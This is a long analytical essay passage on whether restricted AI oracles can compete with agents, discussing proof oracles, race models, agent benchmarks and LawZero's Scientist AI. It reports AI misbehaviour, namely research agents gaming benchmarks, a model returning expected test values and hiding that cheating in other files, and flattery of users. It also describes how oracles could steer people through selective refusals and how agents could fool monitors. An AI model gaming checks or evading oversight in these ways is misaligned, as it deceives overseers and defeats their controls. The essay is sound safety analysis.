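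A one-time cost matters less as more people use the system. Suppose one restriction adds $100 million to the cost of training. Spread over a billion answers, that is 10 cents each. If another restriction requires an hour of human work per answer, at $50 an hour, the same billion answers cost an extra $50 billion, or 500 times as much. A widely used oracle could probably remain competitive with the first cost, but not with the second unless its answers were very valuable.

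For a specialized oracle, the extra training can cost more per question than the human work. If the oracle answered only 10,000 questions, its maker would have to recover $10,000 of extra training cost from each, compared with $50 for human work. A drug company choosing which compounds to test might still pay that much, since a single failed trial can cost millions.

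## Could a restricted oracle be worth building even if it lost the market?

Losing the market matters only if the oracle's value depends on many people using it. A company that sells forecasts needs an oracle roughly as good as its competitors', but a research group that wants answers to a few important questions could use a restricted oracle that nobody would buy.

But an oracle used by one group doesn't stop others from building dangerous agents. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, asked LessWrong readers for suggestions. One commenter objected that an AI that doesn't destroy the world doesn't automatically save it, and wondered why even questions that would save a few million lives mattered by comparison. That standard is harsh, since saving a few million lives would justify almost any research project, but supporters of restricted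 oracles still need to explain how an unpopular system could change what other people build.

### Agreeing to stop at oracles

In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave five reasons for rejecting the competitive objection:

- people could use an oracle to design a better oracle or a safe agent;
- they will have to agree on limits at some stage anyway;
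- turning an oracle into a dangerous agent would take extra technical work;
- a rule that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen is clear, and outsiders might be able to check it;
- the arrangement may need to last only until people understand AI much better.

Byrnes offered these with low confidence. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post has some errors, which he didn't list, and doesn't reflect his current thinking. He also assumed that someone had already built a capable oracle that gives honest answers. He was arguing against the claim that nobody should bother trying to build such an oracle because it would be uncompetitive.

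Byrnes argues that every safe design has a more powerful and less safe alternative. For example, an agent built to limit its side effects will achieve less than one without that limit. Technical work can't remove the temptation to build the more powerful system, so at some point people have to agree not to go further. He suggests stopping at oracles, which could already supply new technology and better decisions.

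This shows that some agreement is necessary, but some agreements are harder to keep than others. The greater the advantage of agents over oracles, the more anyone gains by breaking a rule that permits only oracles, so Gwern's arguments about speed and learning still matter. One commenter on the post went further, arguing that an unrestricted agent will always outperform a person with an oracle, so any such arrangement would be temporary.

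Byrnes replies that a clear rule is easier to enforce. Auditors could check whether a system does anything except display pixels, but they would struggle to decide whether an agent's side effects were small enough. Suppose a company loses 100 if auditors catch it cheating. Under a vague rule about agents, cheating might bring in 5 and carry a 2% chance of detection. The expected penalty is 2, so the company cheats. Under the oracle rule, cheating might bring in 30 but carry a 50% chance of detection. The expected penalty is 50, so the company obeys. If the chance of detection were only 20%, the expected penalty would be 20 and the company would cheat.

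The rule is also stricter than it sounds. When a commenter asked about a phone assistant that calls a hospital on request, Byrnes said it would definitely be an agent. He would still allow narrow robots and automated systems, though he wasn't sure where to draw the line. Kaj Sotala replied that there may be no clear line. A company that had been upgrading its software for years would insist the next version was still narrow, especially if stopping would help a competitor.

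#### When the person adds nothing

Sotala's other objection was that a person can technically remain in the loop without making much difference. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) had already noted that such a person might lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to check the advice. Officials often follow procedures to the letter because it protects them from blame, and following a trusted AI would protect them even better. Sotala also mentions robots that locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always shoot where the robot points, giving the robot its own gun would make little difference.

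A robot that displayed the sniper's position on a screen would obey Byrnes's rule, which limits what the machine does. But the rule's safety benefit depends on what people do next, which auditors would find much harder to check than the machine's actions.

The rule suits some restricted designs better than others. Auditors could check a low-bandwidth oracle by comparing every answer with the approved list. A counterfactual oracle differs from other forecasters in how its developers reward it, which users can't see from its answers, so auditors would have to inspect the random draw, the grading system and the training records.

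#### How much extra work an agent would take

Byrnes worried that a rogue employee could turn off the part of a safe agent that asks for permission. Converting an oracle into an agent should be harder, though he thought the barrier was probably not very high and might not exist. Tallinn's trick of having a program carry out each answer would work less well with a stolen low-bandwidth oracle, because the answers would still come from a list. But if the limit were only a filter on a system able to write freely, the thief could remove the filter.

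Another commenter suggested restricting access to computer chips instead. Only a few factories make the most powerful chips, and large data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Restricting chips would make it harder to convert a stolen oracle if the conversion needed a lot of computing. The commenter added that the restriction could backfire by leaving a large stock of unused computing power, which would make later progress more sudden.

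Byrnes's last reason, which he took from Christiano and was least happy with, is that a solution has to last only until new ideas have made all current thinking about AI obsolete. He called this a cop-out but admitted there was some truth in it. Whether a temporary solution is enough depends on what people accomplish in the meantime, and especially on whether the oracle can help them find the next solution.

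### Can a restricted oracle help to design its successor?

Byrnes proposed that people ask an oracle how to improve it, make the changes themselves and repeat until it is powerful enough. They could also ask it how to build a safe agent. A commenter replied that an oracle able to answer such technical questions would already be very capable, so the hard part would be over. The hard part of making it capable may be over by then, but its owners could still need help with safety.

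The restrictions are a more serious obstacle. A design for a safe agent is a long document, and no event within a reasonable time would show that it was right. A low-bandwidth oracle couldn't write one that long, and a counterfactual oracle could only predict a design that people would have produced. A restricted oracle would have to contribute by answering smaller questions, with answers that someone or something can grade.

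#### Answers with only one correct form

The post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes how a sealed system might give long answers without any choice about what they contain. In the simplest version, people state a theorem and the AI sends a proof to an automatic checker. The checker reports whether the proof is valid and then discards the proof, so people learn one bit without reading anything the AI wrote.

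To get a design, they write an exact specification and ask for the shortest design that meets it, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short, so that only one answer is correct. They can find it with yes-or-no questions, such as whether any valid design is shorter than 512 bits, or whether a valid design of the shortest length begins with a 1. If the design is at most 1,024 bits long, they need ten questions to find its length and about one more per bit to find its contents.

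A checker can confirm a "yes" by examining an example. Confirming a "no" takes an interactive proof, in which the checker asks the AI a series of questions based on random numbers the AI can't see. If the claim is false, the AI is very unlikely to answer every question consistently.

This makes it safer to have an oracle spell out a text digit by digit. Because the specification determines every digit, a 1,000-bit answer can be as safe as a one-bit answer.

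But the AI can still fail to answer, and nobody can tell inability from refusal. Twenty questions allow about a million patterns of answers and failures, and the AI could choose one that steers people towards a particular plan. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests fixing the sequence of questions in advance, but says this could be a severe handicap. Armstrong and O'Rourke's short episodes would help, since an oracle that cares only about the current reward gains nothing by withholding a proof it could provide.

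The larger difficulty is writing the specification. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* offers 20 uses for an extremely powerful theorem prover. One defines an AI as aligned if a simulation of everyone alive, given unlimited time to study the world the AI created, would agree that the AI was aligned. Nobody knows how to express that in mathematics a checker could use. After commenters objected that most entries had the same problem, the author estimated that only two or three would be practical with systems likely to exist before AI becomes vastly superhuman.

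#### Research that experiments can grade

Other safety research produces a measurable result. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. He proposes doing a huge amount of it and using the results to help automate conceptual research. He notes that conceptual research is harder to evaluate because the main check is people thinking about it, which is comparatively weak.

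Recent experiments support the optimistic half of this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This resembles the problem people will face in supervising AI more capable than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

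Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents also scored well in ways that didn't solve the problem. On the mathematics data, they found that the most common answer to a question was often right. On the programming data, they worked out which model had probably written each solution, then used that to guess whether it was correct. Limiting how often they could submit results suppressed this cheating only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

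These were agents, whereas an oracle would have needed people to run its experiments. Suppose the agents' 800 hours of work consisted of 400 two-hour experiments. If a person took 15 minutes to read each suggestion and start the experiment, that would add 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. That delay would be a serious disadvantage in a market, but a group with a year to spare could accept it. A low-bandwidth oracle could choose each experiment from a list, with the measured score as its reward, though people would have to think of the methods on the list.

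*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extends this work to ten kinds of bad behavior. Anthropic reports that the best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The 28 people in the comparison each had at least a year of technical experience and a paper on the relevant failure. But the results cover only failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

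#### Judging whether the successor is safe

Someone eventually has to decide whether all this evidence shows that the next system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this step could go badly wrong even if the AI doing the research has no hidden aims. Researchers can't safely put a dangerous system in charge of something important to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much those tests show. Human judgement about such questions is often systematically wrong, and here the first serious mistake might be impossible to correct.

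Combining the tests is also difficult. Suppose a dangerous system has a 30% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all the tests depend on the same false assumption, and that the system would therefore pass them all, its chance of passing all ten is about 5%. Evaluators could describe each test accurately and still be far too confident in their overall conclusion.

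Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI can also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

A restricted oracle would avoid some of this. If experiments determine its reward, it isn't rewarded for impressing reviewers, and a low-bandwidth oracle doesn't write arguments. A counterfactual oracle that predicts human research should mostly reproduce familiar human mistakes. But people would still have to combine the results, and neither design lets them check their judgement in doing so. Byrnes's first reason holds only in part. A restricted oracle could improve many components of a safer system, but its owners couldn't use it to establish reliably that the complete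 system was safe.

### A few questions from a group with a lead

In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested using an oracle to help with AI safety. A group ahead of its rivals could do this without selling anything. It would ask the oracle a few questions, use the answers to build a safer system, and then either deploy it or show others how to build it.

The group would need a long enough lead to finish its plan. Suppose the plan has 20 steps, and a low-bandwidth oracle's answer to each takes three weeks to test. If users must grade each answer before asking for the next, the plan takes 60 weeks, so a two-year lead would be enough but a one-year lead would not. A counterfactual oracle with a 1% erasure rate would be faster if nothing went wrong, but it would have about an 18% chance of losing at least one of the 20 answers. It would also have to be accurate before the group started,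 since it would probably get no grades during the plan.

The group would also need answers it could check. One suggestion from LessWrong discussions around 2012 was to mix in questions whose answers people already know, so that the oracle can't tell a test from a real request. This could expose an oracle that lies indiscriminately, but it would work less well if a capable oracle could recognize which problems people had already solved.

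Finally, other developers would have to adopt the result, and publishing a safe design doesn't oblige them to. A design that made products much slower would probably face the same competitive problem as the oracle. A method that also improved performance would spread more easily. The training problem that Wen and colleagues studied is promising here because developers would want better results from weak supervision even if they cared nothing about safety. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith says he is very worried about the least cautious developers pushing ahead. He thinks restraint will be extremely important even if AI can do much of the safety research, and he expects laws and norms to play a part.

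A group can also lose its lead before it finishes the plan. Sotala cites the argument that someone close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might reasonably release an AI they knew could be dangerous. A group about to lose its lead could similarly decide to remove the oracle's restrictions. Whether it keeps them depends on how far ahead it is and how much it fears its rivals winning.

### How large a handicap can a leader afford?

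Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled this choice. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. With an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

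If every team knows every capability, the result depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

so this is the most safety the leader can afford, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead makes the race safer, and greater enmity makes it more dangerous.

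Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. When μ is 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
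| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk by making a weak, reckless team less likely to win. Higher values of μ always reduce the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

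#### Two teams, 1.0 and 0.8

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0, its rival has 0.8, and both know this. The lead is 0.2. With an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 60%. The leader can be completely safe only if enmity is 0.2 or less.

These results are so bleak partly because complete safety lowers a team's score by a full point, five times the size of the lead. A restricted oracle would be valuable if it provided safety with a smaller loss of score. Suppose the leader could use one to avoid disaster completely, with a penalty of 0.1 or 0.3, while its rival still had only the ordinary methods.

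| Oracle's penalty | Leader's score | Rival's best score, with no precautions | Can the rival win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Yes, with a safety level below 0.1 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the leader wins safely however much the teams dislike each other. With a penalty of 0.3, the rival can win, but only by accepting at least a 90% chance of disaster. That gamble is worth at most 0.1 to the rival, compared with 1 − e if it lets the leader win, so the rival would take it only if enmity (e) were above 0.9. At that level of enmity, the leader would do better to abandon the oracle and race with ordinary precautions, which brings back a disaster risk of nearly 80%.

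So a leader may be able to accept a handicap larger than its lead without being overtaken, if catching up is dangerous enough to deter its rival. That danger depends heavily on the model's assumption that a team gains exactly as much score as it gives up in safety. If the rival could overtake with only a 20% chance of disaster, it would do so whenever enmity was above 0.2.

The leader may not know how large its lead is, either. If the lead were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, a leader with a penalty of 0.1 would stay ahead of a completely reckless rival 75% of the time, compared with only 25% for a leader with a penalty of 0.3.

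#### What the model leaves out

Each team in the model chooses its precautions once. A commenter in the discussion *AI arms race* objected that a laboratory might become far more careful once its leaders believed their current work could be catastrophic. That would weaken the conclusion that teams are safer when they don't know their own progress. Another commenter suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

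Regulation could change the result of the two-team example. When the oracle's penalty is 0.3, the reckless rival leads by 0.1. If a law forced the rival to take precautions that carried a penalty of 0.15, the team with the oracle would be back in front, by 0.70 to 0.65. The law wouldn't need to make the rival use an oracle, or even make the rival's system very safe.

Liability would help with smaller accidents. In the model, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, including the team that causes it. If a company had to pay for the damage its AI caused, an accident could cost it more than losing the race, and cutting corners would become less attractive. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster if the damage would far exceed what the company could pay, or if nobody would survive to sue.

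Buyers who will pay for trust would also help the leader. A hospital or a central bank might pay extra for forecasts from a system that gains nothing by influencing its readers. If the leader could use that money for computing and staff and raise its capability by more than 0.1, it would overcome the larger penalty without any new law. Buyers would need to be able to verify the restriction, which is easier when the system is limited to a short list of answers than when it relies on a hidden grading system.

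The model also understates the leader's difficulties by having a single finish line. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies benefit from having the best system throughout the race. A company that loses customers to agents this year has less to spend on research next year. If the oracle's poor sales reduced the leader's advantage by 0.05 a year, a lead of 0.2 would be gone in four years, even if the penalty for using the oracle were zero. A group that expected to lose the market would therefore need funding from another source, such as a government or a charity. It could also sell agents and keep the oracle for its own safety research, but those agents would add to the competition that makes restricted oracles hard to sustain.

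## What has happened to oracles and agents since?

In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In 2016 Gwern predicted that tools would be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than agents. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum discussion, asked whose view was turning out to be right.

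Neither prediction included a date or a measurement, but events could still support or undermine each. If Karnofsky was right, the first general AI systems to reach a mass market would advise people and leave them to act, and the leading developers would keep building systems that way. If Gwern was right, developers would turn their question-answering systems into agents because customers wanted agents, and the agents' advantage would grow as the models improved.

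### Question answering came first

Karnofsky was right about the order. The first widely used general AI products were chatbots that only replied in text. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million two years later, as Tech.eu reported in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users* (2025). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users across the whole company in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That total doesn't separate people who ask questions from people who hand over tasks, since the same products now answer questions and carry out tasks.

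These chatbots were unrestricted oracles. They write pages of free-form text, hold long conversations and answer questions that nobody could grade. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on which answers people approve of, so it can score well by pleasing its readers, which both restricted designs try to avoid rewarding. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite flattery as a present-day result of this training, and warn that it can harm vulnerable users by confirming dangerous beliefs or plans.

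The popularity of chatbots shows an enormous demand for answers that come with explanations and allow follow-up questions. It is weak evidence that people would pay for an oracle that picks from a list of 32 answers, or for one that forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

### Then developers built agents

In 2023, a commenter in the forum discussion credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in chatbots but judged that Gwern's prediction was winning, because developers were turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could. The companies soon made this their stated plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, collects their announcements from 2025. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that agents might join the workforce that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to an "age of AI agents", and Google announced a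 method for showing an agent a task once so that it could plan similar ones. According to the supplement, companies built agents because users wanted them and investors were excited about them.

This counts heavily against the second half of Karnofsky's prediction. He expected anyone who released an agent to be defying conventional wisdom about safety. Instead, the largest developers released agents openly and competed over whose could do more.

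Agents have improved quickly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

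A 27-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days. It doesn't measure how long the model runs. Suppose someone needs two hours to check each attempt, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. A finished job then takes two attempts and four hours of checking on average, instead of 27 hours of work. A person still has to review the finished work, but an oracle's user has to carry out every step.

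The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. Agents attempt freelance projects that professionals had been paid to do, and the score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even the best agent still fell short on most projects, but a customer who could tell the good results from the bad would already save a lot of money.

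Neither measurement compares an agent with an oracle. Gwern claimed that an agent beats a tool and its user working together. Testing that directly would mean giving the same projects to professionals who could consult the same model but had to do the work themselves, and on some projects they might still do better than the agent. The evidence that agents have the commercial advantage comes mostly from what companies chose to build and what customers asked for. Even Bengio, who is trying to build an alternative, accepts that the world is demanding agents.

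#### Which of Gwern's arguments held up

Gwern's economic argument, that people would slow the system down, has held up well. The evidence is more mixed for his argument that acting makes a system more intelligent. In a 2026 podcast interview with Bengio for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin recalled that a year or two earlier, models had been extremely knowledgeable but struggled to navigate a web page. Developers had to give them a lot of extra training to make them useful as agents. The models gained most of their knowledge first, from predicting text, and learned to act later. This fits the reply that prediction supplies most of an agent's intelligence, though it doesn't show how much further the models could have gone without learning from their own actions.

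Agents have also advanced quickly on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This is a problem for restricted oracles, which also need checkable answers. If a machine can immediately grade an oracle's answers, it can usually grade an agent's work too, and developers can train the agent on those grades. Oracles have better prospects in areas such as forecasting, where the answer is all the user needs and AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters.

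Agents built from language models also turned out to be better at understanding instructions than some early writers had feared. A standard worry was that a machine told to fill a cauldron would flood the room to make sure the cauldron was full. A commenter in the 2023 discussion pointed out that chatbots normally interpret such requests with common sense. But a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, and users said it hid some of this cheating in other files. Its training had rewarded success at tasks, so the case for limiting what a system gains from its outputs remained after agents became popular.

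### The restricted designs never entered the market

No developer appears to have released an oracle trained with erasures, or one confined to a short list of answers to keep it from manipulating its users. A company could be using erasures without saying so, but the published examples are small or hypothetical, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation of 26 companies and the proposal to withhold a medical risk score from some patients.

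Many AI systems do choose from a fixed list for other reasons. A spam filter, for example, has two possible answers. Bengio says in the interview that some of the monitors companies use on their agents are small networks trained on labeled examples to predict harm. A monitor that can only allow or block an action conveys one bit, like the smallest low-bandwidth oracle. But its answers are presumably short because a program has to act on them quickly and cheaply, not because anyone fears what a longer answer might do to its readers. It is also graded on past examples, so influencing events would do less to improve its grades.

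The competition since 2022 has therefore been between agents and unrestricted oracles. It shows something about the value of acting without waiting for people, but it doesn't measure how much usefulness oracles lose through erasures or short lists. It still provides indirect evidence, because a software company that prefers an agent to a chatbot that writes whole programs is unlikely to choose an oracle that can only name the file with the bug. A trader who wants a single probability loses much less from the restriction, so the move to agents is poor evidence about what that trader would buy.

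It is also unclear why nobody tried. Developers may have considered the restrictions and decided that the drawbacks were too great. Or they may have seen no need for them, because both designs assume an arbitrarily intelligent system, and the chatbots of 2023 were obviously nothing like that. In that case, the absence of restricted oracles is almost no evidence about whether they could compete.

Sales figures and the Remote Labor Index also don't show how much a restricted oracle would help a safety research group. Customers pay for finished work, which is also what the index counts, but a group deciding which of 32 experiments to run next wants advice it can trust. No one has published a trial that measures this kind of help, and the market record neither supports nor refutes the optimistic view.

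### Scientist AI

The main current attempt to build a powerful AI that isn't an agent comes from LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded it in June 2025 to develop a system called Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that agency depends on how much a system can do, how strongly it is directed at goals and how intelligent it is. The paper proposes limiting the first two while increasing intelligence.

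At its center is a predictor. It receives a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

D is a fixed dataset. The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions given all the data. Training pushes the predictor's answer Q towards this posterior.

Most of the data is ordinary text, which contains mistakes and lies, so LawZero plans to label nearly all of it as a record of what somebody said. A much smaller part, such as proved theorems, the output of computer programs and some scientific measurements, would be labeled as fact. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to explain why they wrote it, and one possible explanation is that the Earth really is flat. The predictor must assign that explanation a probability, which should be low because a flat Earth conflicts with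 so much other data. Users can then use the fact label to ask about the world, instead of asking what a person would probably say.

For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Users can read these steps as an explanation of the answer.

#### Which restrictions it keeps

Bengio and colleagues credit earlier work on oracles but drop most of the restrictions that made Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs hard to use.

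| | Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs | Scientist AI's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What earns a good score | An accurate hidden answer, or a good choice from a list | Explaining data collected before training |
| Hidden answers | The counterfactual oracle needs them | None |
| Possible answers | A forecast that a machine can grade, or an entry on the list | A probability for any true-or-false statement, with reasons |
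| Questions that nobody can grade later | Mostly ruled out | Allowed |
| Protection against a harmful answer | No reward for answers people read, or a list checked by people | No reward for consequences, and a program that withholds risky answers |

The principle behind the counterfactual oracle survives. Training should never reward an answer for its effect on the people who read it, a requirement LawZero calls consequence invariance. Under this principle, developers also may not choose between versions of the predictor by how well each version's published forecasts turned out, a mistake that could easily undo the other designs.

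Dropping the need for later grades makes the predictor far more useful, but it also removes a check. The system would learn the label for facts mostly from mathematics, programs and science, and people would then ask it about politics or psychology. When Wiblin asked whether this would work, Bengio replied that if it failed, the system would likely give probabilities far from 0 and 1, showing that it was unsure. That would be fairly harmless. But the 2026 paper treats the ability to carry the label over to new subjects as an assumption that still needs testing, and confident but wrong predictions about politics would be hard to catch.

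#### Self-confirming forecasts

The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues relied partly on forecasts for a world that the system can't affect, so it shared the counterfactual oracle's main drawback. The 2026 version can avoid this by having the system predict what would happen if each possible forecast were published, and look for one that would come true.

Where several forecasts would each come true if published, ordinary program code chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect. In the example of a possible bank run, a forecast of either 10% or 90% would be correct once published, and the rule could pick 10% because it leads to less harm. Whoever writes the rule makes this choice, not the predictor. For some questions, no acceptable rule may exist. If people would vote for whichever candidate a trusted system named, the code should name nobody, and the 2025 proposal would withhold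 such an answer.

#### Withholding risky answers

The same predictor also serves as what LawZero calls a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the code asks how likely some specified harm H is if people see the answer and how likely it is if they don't. It withholds the answer if

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

where logit p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p) and α is a limit that people choose. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the difference is about 0.69. A limit of 0.5 would block it.

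Small risks can still add up. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the odds of the harm by 5%. The difference is about 0.05 each time, so all 100 pass, but if their effects multiply, the chance of harm rises from 0.1% to about 12%. Bengio and colleagues recognize this problem and leave designing a limit on the total for later work. The rule also assumes that saying nothing is safe, which would be wrong if the withheld answer were a warning that a dam was about to fail.

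#### The argument that training won't produce a schemer

Nothing so far rules out a predictor that has picked up goals of its own during training and lies when it matters. The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns this possibility. Take all the predictors that a random starting point could produce and sort them into groups with similar training scores. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

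P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common, the risk is no more than 1 in 10,000. This bound follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether the initial fraction and the multiplier really are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated lies. In their example, a predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a predictor could make all of them for a single reason, such as a mistaken belief that a certain kind of flattery is harmless. If one predictor in 10,000 held that belief, R would be at least 1 in 10,000.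 The paper presents the calculation only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence.

They expect C to be small because training never rewards consequences, so it doesn't directly favor the dangerous predictors. Hubinger's earlier worry that training may favor systems with simple, general goals is a reason to doubt this. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Researchers could disprove the claim by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

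### How LawZero answers the competitive objection

LawZero's most direct reply, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training a Scientist AI should cost about as much as training today's models, since it can use the same kinds of network and the same raw data, with a different objective and different labels. He expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model of the same size, because its reasoning has to be consistent and because it learns causal relationships, which stay the same when circumstances change.

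Wiblin was skeptical, and said that if this were true, he would expect AI companies to be investing in it. Bengio answered that the companies were absorbed in competing through small improvements, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He has since published it, so that part of his explanation will weaken with time.

LawZero's first product is supposed to be a guardrail that would estimate the harm from each action another company's agent proposes and block the most harmful ones. This part of its plan avoids competing with agents, since a seller of guardrails gains customers as agents spread. Wiblin estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent it watched would double the total cost of training. Bengio thought that was roughly right, though he said a guardrail could use less computing because it specializes in predicting harm. Companies already pay for monitors, but Bengio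 argues that a clever agent could fool a small monitor, while a large one is itself an agent that companies can't fully trust.

The last part of the plan is to build an agent. Once people have an honest predictor, they can ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal without causing harm, and have a program take the best one. Tallinn made a similar point in 2011, when he said that a simple program could turn an oracle into an agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that bad actors might do this. In the interview, Bengio described a careful version as the next step in the research. The plan thus incorporates much of Gwern's prediction, since it assumes that customers will keep demanding agents. It is meant to make those agents safer by building them on a predictor.

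Bengio thinks this can work if developers train the part that chooses actions together with the guardrail, the part that judges harm. An agent trained separately might learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Training both as one network would let developers steer the agent away from cases where the guardrail is unsure. But the 2026 theorem doesn't cover such agents, so the safety argument is so far strongest for the version that Bengio says is least in demand.

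He also answers the older argument that oracles learn less because they can't run experiments. A good predictor can estimate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty and recommend which one to run. It can also learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. But it would still need retraining to absorb the results fully.

### What critics say

Commenters on the 2025 paper questioned whether predicting and acting are as distinct as the paper suggests. One pointed out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone calls its top-rated output a move, although nothing inside it has changed. The same commenter said that several theories of the world might fit the data equally well, and that a superintelligent system could choose the one whose answers suited it without anyone noticing.

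Another commenter defended the proposal's basic idea without relying on a sharp line. They argued that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes in the world, the later those outcomes are measured and the more closely the system interacts with its surroundings. A system rewarded for a company's share price over several years would be near the high-risk end, a predictor scored only on its own output would be near the low-risk end, and today's chatbots would be somewhere between. This seems to me the better way to think about it, and it supports LawZero's choice of training method without implying that the result must be harmless.

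*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that the project hasn't thought through the consequences of success, and expects it to suffer the same failures as agents. A version of this worry applies even if the predictor behaves as intended. A company could learn from an honest predictor that its plan for a superintelligent agent was likely to end in disaster, but only if it asked. Others might ask only how to build the agent, and a very accurate predictor would help them do it sooner. LawZero's guardrail could block such requests only while it remained switched on.

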